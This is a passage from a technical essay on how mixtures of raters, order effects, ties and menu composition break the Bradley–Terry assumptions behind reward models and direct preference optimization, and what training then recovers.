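Every rater satisfies the Bradley–Terry model, and no rater prefers b to a, c to b or c to a. Yet the pooled choices violate the product rule, with a cycle sum of 0.63. The decisive raters already choose correctly 90% of the time, so widening the score gap can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points. The indifferent raters stay at 50% however wide the gap is. The pooled probability of choosing a over c therefore can't exceed 0.75, whereas the product rule requires 0.845. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, so a test of transitivity would not reveal the violation.

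*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry raters fit no single Bradley–Terry model, by comparing the probabilities of opposite cycles. The product rule requires these probabilities to be equal. Here, if a different rater judges each pair, the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a has a probability of 12.5%, and its reverse 6.7%.

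If the same rater judges all three pairs and each rater's choices are independent, the two cycles are equally likely for each rater. They are therefore equally likely in the whole population, at about 6.7% each. Giving all three pairs to the same rater would therefore help to show whether a failure of the product rule comes from pooling raters.

Lapses of attention can produce the same pooled probabilities. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a quality q, the probability that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model rather than choosing at random. If every rater has a q of 0.5 and the same scores as the decisive raters in the example, the pair probabilities are again 0.7, 0.7 and 0.744. Here the product rule fails for each rater too, because lapses occur separately in each judgement, so the two cycles have different probabilities even when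 one person judges all three pairs.

If the data record who made each judgement, the model can include a multiplier for each rater's decisiveness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a common way to relax the assumption that all raters share one mechanism. In the example, the indifferent raters would have a multiplier of zero and the others a multiplier of one, which would make the model correct again. These multipliers would not help if raters wanted different things. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report other researchers' result that choices between pairs cannot identify the different types of rater in a population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

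### How much decisiveness varies

The clearest measurements of individual decisiveness come from a visual task. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in every comparison, which is impossible with answers to most prompts.

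For each person, Xing estimated how much the log-odds of choosing the better bar rose when the true difference increased by one step. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. If one rater from each extreme judged equal numbers of pairs, they would together choose the better bar 77% of the time at a difference of one step and 85% at two steps. Under the product rule, 77% at one step implies 92% at two.

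Pooling everyone would cause a smaller error, because most people fall between these extremes. Xing reports that the pooled choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14. The estimates reflect eyesight and effort as well as attention. The experiment shows that people can differ greatly in decisiveness on a simple task, but it does not measure how much people who rate language-model answers differ.

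The same experiment suggests that response times can help distinguish equally good answers from answers whose difference is hard to notice, since either can produce an even split of choices. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times carried information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not. According to Xing, annotation platforms typically record these times. It is uncertain how well the method would work for long answers, where reading time would also vary.

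To study how decisively raters choose between two answers, Bakshi and colleagues used human judgements of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. The data include pairs in which the same language model wrote both summaries of a post, which is important because developers often ask raters to compare two answers from the model they are training. Bakshi and colleagues gave each summary its own score and each rater a separate decisiveness, and allowed for an advantage to the summary shown first.

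Across 177,467 comparisons, pairs of summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as pairs of one human and one model summary (interval 1.08 to 1.24). But the effect was absent in the training data alone, where the multiplier was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08), and the multiplier in the validation data was 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18). The figure for the whole dataset is higher than for either part, so differences between the parts may have contributed to it.

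Other checks count against similarity as the explanation. Among pairs written by language models, decisiveness fell as the summaries became more alike in meaning, and raters said they were less confident about same-model pairs than the fitted scores would suggest. A more precise simulation barely changed the multiplier for same-model pairs but raised the different-family multiplier from 1.04 to 1.15. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive. The evidence that near-copies are judged more decisively is so far much stronger for language models on a leaderboard than for answers in reward-model data.

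### Disagreement and majority labels

Raters often disagree even when they have detailed criteria. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of 1,331 pairs of legal answers for testing reward models, reports that two people who independently judged a sample of about 67 pairs agreed around 80% of the time. As with one person's repeated judgements, this figure can't show whether raters lean towards one answer in every pair or are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. The first case would produce moderate gaps in reward scores for every pair, and the second a mixture of huge gaps and ties.

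Many datasets reduce several judgements of a pair to one majority label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a vote of 3 to 2 then has the same effect on training as a vote of 5 to 0. The Bradley–Terry loss does not require a single label per pair. If the data keep all five votes as separate records, the loss for the 3–2 pair is lowest at log-odds of 0.41, while the loss for the 5–0 pair is lowest at the largest reward gap the network can produce.

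Majority labels also exaggerate the gaps between items. If each rater chooses a over b with probability 0.70, a majority of five does so with probability 0.84, which almost doubles the log-odds. Majority labels can also break the product rule slightly even when individual choices obey it exactly. Suppose individuals choose a over b with probability 0.70, b over c with probability 0.70, and a over c with probability 0.845, as the rule requires. The corresponding probabilities for a majority of five are 0.837, 0.837 and 0.971, but the rule requires 0.963 for a over c.

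Huang and colleagues give a pair more weight in training when its reliable raters agree. They assume that each pair has one true preference (a win for either answer or a tie) and estimate how often each rater reports it correctly. For five equally reliable raters, their measure of agreement is 1 for a 5–0 vote and 0.03 for a 3–2 vote, but an evenly split pair keeps a weight of one half in the final formula. The method still treats disagreement mainly as error, which poorly describes raters who want different kinds of answer.

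*PEBS* (2026) observes that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who may match no actual person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that some raters may have no preference and answer only because the task demands it. Others have stable preferences but understand the question differently. For example, "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question would expose the missing preferences but not the differences in interpretation.

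When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were ratings, not choices between two answers, so they don't test the product rule, but they show that the result can depend heavily on which raters a dataset includes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they object that the same 75% could come from the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

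Dataset builders often remove pairs that raters disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on which output was better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests reward models only on pairs that people rated "much better", because their "slightly better" judgements were too inconsistent. Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close comparisons that could show how choice probabilities change when score gaps are small.

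### Order, other answers, independence and ties

The remaining assumptions come from parts of the likelihood other than the product rule. Order effects are easy to find when a language model acts as the rater. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had language models judge the same pair of answers in both orders. On average they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons, and they tended to favour the answer shown first. This tendency was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness. It was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

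The size of the effect depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, significantly more than expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. Order can have large effects on individual questions even when the average effect is small. For both judges, it had a significant effect on 24 of the 29.

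Comparable figures for people who rate language-model answers are scarce. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where people made aesthetic comparisons, the share of wins for the option labelled A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across raters. If the better option was labelled A more often, that would explain some or all of the excess without bias. In the bar experiment, looking at one bar for a second longer went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. Attention may affect the choice, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

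Randomizing the order prevents it from favouring particular answers, but it doesn't restore the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Suppose that being shown first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. An answer with a true lead of 1 then wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, or 69% overall, instead of 73%. An answer with a lead of 2 wins 84.2% overall, while the product rule implies 83.3% from two successive leads of 1, each winning 69% of the time. This departure from the product rule is small, but every score gap shrinks. Adding a position term to the likelihood would correct both errors if the advantage of being shown first were the same in every comparison.

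If a rater picks the best of four answers, the developer can record the winner as having beaten each of the other three. Under the constant-ratio rule, these records give the correct odds for every pair. But if near-copies take choices mainly from each other, the records depend on which answers appeared together. The PRISM ratings offer limited evidence that this happens, because the only clear shift was for one pair of Claude versions.

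Independence fails when something affects several judgements at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state may change during annotation and systematically distort the labels. It proposes an audit but does not measure the size of the distortion. If such distortions differ at random between sessions, the data contain less information than the same number of independent judgements would. If they push most raters in the same direction, the scores are biased, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't correct the bias.

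Whether it is safe to drop ties depends on why raters call them. In R. R. Davidson's 1970 model, ties are a third outcome, and removing them leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. But raters might instead call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below some threshold, as in Glenn and David's 1960 version of Thurstone's model. With logistic noise and a threshold of 1, an answer with a true lead of 1 wins 81% of the decisive judgements, instead of the 73% it would win without a threshold. An answer with a lead of 2 wins 93.9%, while the product rule applied to two leads of 1 gives 94.6%. Dropping ties in this case makes the answers look further apart than they are and causes a small violation of the rule.

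Some developers ask how strong each preference is and use the replies in training. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, describe a common variant of the loss that subtracts a margin m from the score gap:

−log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected) − m).

Using a larger margin for stronger preferences trains the network to score those answers further apart. With equal scores and a margin of 1, the formula gives each answer a probability of only 0.27 of winning, so the two probabilities add up to 0.54 instead of 1. In the threshold model, the missing 0.46 is the probability of a tie. The margin changes how the network learns its scores, but each answer still has one score, so the gap between answers A and C is still the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

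Because people use rating scales differently, Chittepu and colleagues ask raters which of two preferences is stronger rather than asking them to rate each one. If a rater says that a beats b by more than c beats d, the score gap between a and b must be larger than the gap between c and d. These answers could test the idea of a single scale more directly than ordinary choices do, because the gaps would have to be ordered consistently across many pairs, as in Davidson and Marschak's quadruple condition.

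### Why preference data seldom test the product rule

Most preference datasets contain too few comparisons per prompt to test the product rule. Sun and colleagues describe a typical case in which N answers appear in only N/2 comparisons, so each answer meets one opponent once. A prompt with one pair has no third answer to form a loop, so the usual count of conditions is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and any outcome is compatible with some pair of scores. In the Arena log they also describe, each language model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

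The network makes up for the lack of repeated comparisons by learning from similar answers to other prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. This result justifies the method if the Bradley–Terry formula is true, but it is not evidence for the formula. Accurate predictions of which answer wins are not strong evidence for it either, since many other models would predict the same winners.

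Ranked lists provide more pairs but are little better for testing the product rule. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A list of nine answers gives 36 pairs and 84 triples. If the pair probabilities were known, those triples would give 28 independent conditions to test.

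A ranking can't contain a cycle, however. If raters instead judged every pair of nine equally good answers separately, about 21 of the 84 triples would be cyclic on average. If the ranking follows Luce's formula from the top down, splitting it into pairs still gives the right probability for each pair, but the 36 results are far from independent. OpenAI's researchers found that mixing these pairs into the dataset as separate records made the reward model overfit, so they processed all the pairs from one list together.

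The summary data are more useful because they contain about eight comparisons per post. Even with these data, Bakshi and colleagues needed a detailed statistical model to estimate decisiveness, and the results changed with the part of the data they used and the precision of the simulation.

A dedicated test might not need much data if the failures were large. Researchers could take three answers to each of many prompts, use one group of raters to label them a, b and c from best to worst, and have different people judge each of the three pairs. Under the product rule, the two opposite cycles should be equally common. If every prompt had the same probabilities as the pooling example, about 220 prompts, or 660 judgements, would make the expected difference equal to two standard errors. A difference half as large would need roughly four times as many prompts. Repeating the test with one rater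 per triple could show how much of any failure came from differences between raters.

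## What training recovers when the product rule fails

Training minimizes the same loss and gives each answer one score whether or not the raters' choice probabilities obey the product rule. If they don't, no set of scores can match them all, so the resulting scores depend on how the fit distributes error across the pairs.

### The closest set of scores

Suppose raters compare a fixed set of answers to one prompt, the comparisons link all the answers, and no choice is certain. With unlimited data, exactly one set of scores maximizes the likelihood, apart from the arbitrary zero point. Under those scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as in the earlier examples.

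Xing works out what these scores are when all the log-odds are small. Near an even contest the logistic function is almost a straight line, so a score gap of g gives a probability of about 1/2 + g/4. Matching win totals is then nearly the same as choosing the scores that minimize the sum, over all pairs, of

(the pair's share of all comparisons) × (its log-odds − its score gap)².

The fit keeps the part of the log-odds that scores can represent and discards the cyclic part.

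When the product rule fails, the scores depend on the share of comparisons each pair gets. When it holds, the shares make no difference, because some set of scores matches every pair exactly. In the made-up record from earlier, the log-odds were 1.10 for a over b, 1.10 for b over c and 0 for a over c. With equal numbers of comparisons, least squares puts a ahead of b by 0.37. If raters compare a with b ten times as often as each of the other pairs, a's lead over b grows to 0.99 and b's lead over c shrinks to 0.05, although b still beats c three times in four. Two labs could therefore ask the same raters about the same answers and get different scores, however much data they collected, if they divided the comparisons differently among the pairs.

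*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) removes this dependence by giving every pair the same weight, so that the target is well defined even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. It also averages each pair's log-odds over the two orders of presentation, which cancels any fixed bonus for being shown first. However, the method needs an estimated probability for every pair, including pairs that raters seldom or never compared.

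### The best answer can lose first place

Equal weights don't guarantee the right order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds of a choice are the quality gap times an attention multiplier. The table uses multipliers of 0.4, 0.2 and 2, which he says still produce the reversal.

| Pair | Quality gap | Log-odds | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
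|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A beats both of its rivals, yet B comes first in the fitted scores, which are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This happens because the fit reproduces win totals. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 60 times against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120, while B wins about 40 times against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128.

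The example only just satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity and violates the strong version, which would require A to beat C at least 88% of the time. It also requires a large difference in attention, with raters ten times as attentive when they compare B with C as when they compare A with C.

Similarity can cause the same reversal with less extreme numbers. In the earlier example of elimination by aspects, x and y shared most of their features and z shared none with them. When z has a weight of 12, it beats x 54.5% of the time and y 57.1%, while x beats y 66.7% of the time. In 100 comparisons of each pair, x wins 112.1 times on average and z wins 111.7, so x ranks just ahead of z even though z usually beats it. X gains this lead from its comparisons with y, a weaker near-copy. On Chatbot Arena, though, correcting for near-copies hardly changed the leaderboard.

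A more flexible model fitted to the same votes would not necessarily do better. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own attention multiplier, and raters have no other bias, any scores that put the winner of each pair ahead fit the votes perfectly. In his example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit, but so do 100, 1 and 0, so the votes determine the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. If raters can also have a separate bias in each pair, any scores fit, including ones that put C first.

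Some biases don't change the cycle sums. If raters give every concise answer the same bonus, their log-odds can still satisfy the product rule exactly, with each answer's score equal to its quality plus any bonus. The rule tests whether one score per answer is enough to predict choices, but passing it doesn't show that the score measures what the developer wanted.

### Equal sampling preserves the order, uneven sampling may not

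The order does survive if raters compare every pair equally often and strong stochastic transitivity holds. Under these conditions, if a usually beats b, then a does at least as well as b against every other opponent, so a has more wins in total. Zermelo proved that the fitted scores rank options by total wins when all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, so a also gets the higher score.

This result can hold even when there are ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that however common ties are, Davidson's model for ties ranks the players in a balanced tournament in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

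The fitted gaps between options can still be wrong. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the better option wins 3/4 of the time in every pair, however far apart they are. These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity but violate the product rule. The table shows the fitted probabilities when raters compare all six pairs equally often, and when they compare only A–D, C–D and B–C.

| Pair | Actual probability | Fitted to all six pairs | Fitted to three pairs |
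|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.25 (not compared) |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| C over D | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 (not compared) |
| B over D | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.90 (not compared) |
| A over D | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Training on all six pairs recovers the right order, but the model gives the favourite too low a chance of winning against its neighbour in the order, and gives A too high a chance against D. Training on only three pairs (A–D, B–C and C–D) gives the wrong order. If D has strength 1, then C has strength 3 because it beats D at 3 to 1, and B has strength 9 because it beats C at 3 to 1. A is compared only with D, which it also beats at 3 to 1, so it has strength 3. The model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that A would beat B only a quarter of the time.

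The data on these three pairs cannot reveal the mistake. The pairs form a tree, so the model fits them perfectly and there is no cycle sum to check. More votes on the same pairs would only make the wrong order look more certain.

Comparing A with B directly would help, but only with enough comparisons. If the other three pairs have 1,000 comparisons each, A overtakes B after about 280 direct comparisons. With fewer, the indirect evidence outweighs the direct evidence in the model, even though A wins three quarters of the direct comparisons.

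### The defence that only order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can help find good answers without giving accurate choice probabilities. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change which answer is kept. They say the order of the scores is enough for this kind of sampling-based optimization and for contextual bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses an action to suit its circumstances.

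They compare this with ordinary classification. Neural networks are often overconfident, but people use them anyway because they classify accurately. Predicting well-calibrated probabilities may be harder than predicting the winner, so a developer who needs only the winner has no reason to insist on a formula for the probabilities.

The defence also assumes less about raters. Sun and colleagues suppose only that raters are right at least half the time and more often when the quality gap is larger. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models meet this condition, as do many others that violate the product rule. On this view, it hardly matters whether the link is logistic or normal. The Bradley–Terry loss is one convenient way to learn the order. Sun and colleagues also propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's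 log-odds as the score.

This is a good answer to objections about the shape of the link, but a weaker one when decisiveness differs between pairs, because the assumption makes accuracy depend only on the size of the quality gap. In Xing's example, raters judge B against C correctly 88% of the time with a gap of 1, but A against C correctly only 60% of the time with a gap of 2. The proposed classifier also gives B a higher score than A, although A is better, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

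The example with four options shows a second limit. Its raters nearly meet the assumption, and would meet it fully if their accuracy rose slightly with the gap. The scores fitted to three pairs order each of those pairs correctly but wrongly put B above A, a pair that nobody compared. Sun and colleagues measure success by the share of correctly ordered pairs among pairs like those in the data. That share can be 100% even when other pairs are in the wrong order, and a developer who searches for the best answer will rely on those other pairs.

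Their theorem also requires very clean data. For one choice of the theorem's constants, the reward model must predict 99.5% of raters' choices, and raters must be right at least 97.3% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. The theorem then guarantees that the model orders 70% of pairs correctly, minus that small share. The legal raters described earlier agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and no model could predict 99.5% of such raters' choices. A model trained on noisier data can still order pairs correctly, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

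### Where training uses the gaps

Keeping the best of several samples leaves the language model itself unchanged. Developers more often train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, and to stop it from drifting too far they subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi write the objective as

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, the best possible trained model gives it with probability proportional to

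π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β), so they depend on the size of the gap, not just on which reward is higher. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equally often and β is 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the trained model gives the answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the figures are 94%, 5% and 2%.

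The size of the fitted gaps also affects how much training changes the language model on each prompt. When raters find the differences between answers hard to see, their log-odds and the fitted gaps are small, and the penalty keeps the model close to where it started. On a prompt where the differences are obvious, the same penalty allows a much larger change. Training would therefore make the smallest corrections where raters had the most difficulty, even if the real differences there were large and the product rule held for each prompt separately.

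Without the penalty, only the order of the rewards matters, because the best trained model always gives the answer with the highest reward. Sun and colleagues' defence works in that case, but the model's answers lose all variety. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, since it ignores the preferences of minorities.

### Direct preference optimization

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on raters' choices directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimization, starts from the solution above. Solving it for the reward gives

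r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x),

where π is the trained model and Z(x) is the constant that makes its probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Up to this point the derivation assumes nothing about raters. The next step puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The two answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, and the loss becomes

−log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

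The direct preference optimization loss is the reward-model loss with β times the logarithm of π/π₀ as the score. The language model serves as its own reward model and, like a separate reward model, cannot represent a non-zero cycle sum. The claim that direct preference optimization reaches the same result as maximizing the penalized reward depends on the formula being true.

In Xing's example, with equal numbers of comparisons, ample data and β = 0.1, B's lead of 0.12 in the fitted scores would multiply the odds of B over A by about 3.4. Training would push the language model towards B, which raters rejected 60% of the time.

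Identity preference optimization changes the link by replacing the logarithm with a squared loss, (score gap − 1)². According to Raheja and Pochhi, it is meant to prevent overfitting when preferences are certain and log-odds are infinite. If raters choose a over b with probability p, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2p − 1, which never exceeds 1. Each answer still has one score, so values of 2p − 1, rather than log-odds, must now add along a chain. With equal sampling, the method also ranks answers by win totals. In Xing's example, the scores are 0.13 for A and 0.19 for B.

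### Menus of more than two answers

Some developers ask raters to choose from a list of more than two answers, to get more information from each prompt. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make the reward model score the less preferred answers higher. In one example, the prompt asks whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively, and the paper assumes that a large majority of raters prefers GPT-4's answers. The reward model correctly scores GPT-4's answers higher when every list has one answer from each model, but it scores GPT-3.5's answers higher when every list has one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

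They explain the result with a simple model of two kinds of people. Suppose 70% of people want an informative answer and 30% want a concise one, and each person picks at random among the answers of the kind they want. Luce's formula compares the shares of individual answers, so the informative ones look worse when they have to split their votes:

| Informative and concise answers on the menu | Share of each informative answer | Share of each concise answer | Fitted odds, informative over concise |
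|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.33 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7.00 |

When a menu has three informative answers and one concise answer, the reward favors the concise one whenever the majority who prefer informative answers is smaller than 75%. A language model trained on that reward would learn to give short answers that most people don't want. Recording the winner as having beaten each of the other three answers doesn't fix this. If 70% of people prefer informative answers, then in ten such menus an informative answer wins seven times on average, which records seven wins over the concise answer. The concise answer wins three times, but each win counts against three informative answers, so it is recorded as winning nine comparisons.

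This example violates the constant-ratio rule, not the product rule. In pairs, these people choose an informative answer over a concise one 70% of the time and split evenly between two answers of the same kind, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. Xu and colleagues therefore say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which trains a reward model on pairs and then optimizes the language model for reward. But they report that two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, produce badly misaligned behaviour even with ordinary pairs.

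The reversal is severe because every menu has the same lopsided mix. Menus with two answers of each kind would avoid it, but a developer can't easily arrange that without knowing which answers are near-copies. Answers sampled from a single language model tend to include many of its usual kind and few of any other, which gives the unusual ones an advantage.

### What each remedy gives up

The proposed remedies differ in how much of the original model they keep.

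| Remedy | What it can represent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A term for ties | How often raters call ties | Nothing, but cycle sums among decisive choices stay at zero |
| Decisiveness that varies by kind of pair | Sharper choices between near-copies | Prediction from scores alone |
| Correlated noise | Near-copies in pairs and on larger menus | Learning from pairs alone |
| A general preference model | Any pair probabilities, including cycles | One score per answer |

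Davidson's tie term is the smallest change. It makes the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie proportional to v(a), v(b) and δ√(v(a)v(b)), where v(a) and v(b) are the options' strengths. Two equally strong options then tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), so a tie rate of 35% corresponds to a δ of about 1.08. Firth and colleagues extend the term to larger menus, where several options can share first place. They show that the choices without ties still obey Luce's axiom, so the term can't repair a failure of the axiom. It does prevent errors that come from discarding ties or counting them as half wins.

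Multipliers for decisiveness address such failures and still give each option a single score, so the options can be ranked. If someone knew the attention multipliers in Xing's example, dividing the log-odds by them would give quality gaps of 1, 2 and 1, and A would return to first place. But votes alone don't determine a multiplier for each pair, so Bakshi and colleagues used only three. They point out that for votes on two answers their model is a nested logit, with k = 1/λ.

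So few multipliers leave much of the variation between pairs unexplained. Plain scores give the model yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, its close relative, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. The average multiplier for versions, 1.37, raises the prediction only to 57%. (The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it probably exaggerates the typical error.)

Correlated noise is more general, because any two options can share any amount of it. The correlations can be recovered from choices of the best of three options, but not from pairs. To prove this, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first recover the probability of each full ranking. The probability of the ranking a, b, c is the probability that b beats c in a pair, minus the probability that b is the best of the three. For the café customer, the ranking of coffee, tea and milk has probability 0.75 − 0.30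 = 0.45.

A ranking depends only on the differences between impressions, so the impressions of three options can be plotted as a point in a plane. Three lines divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The pair probabilities determine how many standard deviations the centre of the scatter lies from each line. The probabilities of the six rankings then determine the angles between the lines, and the angles determine the correlations. With more options, the results for overlapping triples can be combined in only one way.

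The method needs a lot of data. Every pair of options has to appear together on enough menus, so the number of choices needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. The proven upper limit on that number also depends on the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Halving that probability raises the limit by a factor of at least 16 million. The method may need far fewer choices in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

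Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each model could use one person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person would prefer. In artificial data with strong correlations and equal average appeal, the model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while the logit model and the correlated model trained on pairs were right 50% of the time. On real data, the advantage over the logit model mostly disappeared. Accuracy was 68% against 66% for one set of sushi rankings, and about equal for jokes and films. The model trained on three-way choices still beat the correlated model trained on pairs in nearly every real test, by up to about 5 percentage points, which supports the claim that pairs lack the necessary information.

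Correlations can matter more for choosing a set of answers than for predicting a single choice. The best two-item sushi menu under the logit model was fatty tuna and tuna, the two kinds with the highest scores. The correlated model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who don't care for tuna. The same choice arises when a language model offers a user two drafts.

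Instead of giving each answer a single score, a general preference model takes both answers as input and returns the probability that a rater would choose the first, so it can represent any cycle. The developer then needs a new training goal, because there may be no best answer. The goal in Nash learning, taken from game theory, is a language model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other model. If three answers beat each other in a cycle with equal odds, that model gives each of them a third of the time. In Xing's example, it always gives A, which beats both alternatives, so it avoids the reversal.

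Nash learning has its own weakness, since a narrow majority counts as much as a large one. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study what happens when a language model offers several answers and the user picks one. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% another, a model trained with Nash learning gives the first every time. Ten samples from it are ten copies of that answer, so 49% of users still don't get the one they prefer. Cai and Zheng prove that, in general, extra samples from such a model can't guarantee a win rate noticeably above one half.

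Cai and Zheng propose a different game, with k + 1 players, for a model that offers k answers. Its solution wins with probability at least k/(k + 1) against any model that offers one answer, and no method can guarantee more. This bound is 2/3 for two answers and 9/10 for nine. Like the correlated sushi menu, the solution does better by keeping answers that appeal to different people. These mathematical guarantees assume that the developer knows the population's preferences.

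General preference models also take more computation to use. A reward model can score 16 answers in 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 120. The benefit depends on how much of the raters' behaviour a single score misses. Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models barely improved held-out predictions on the Arena votes. Those votes pool many prompts, so the result does not show whether the models would do better on answers to the same prompt.
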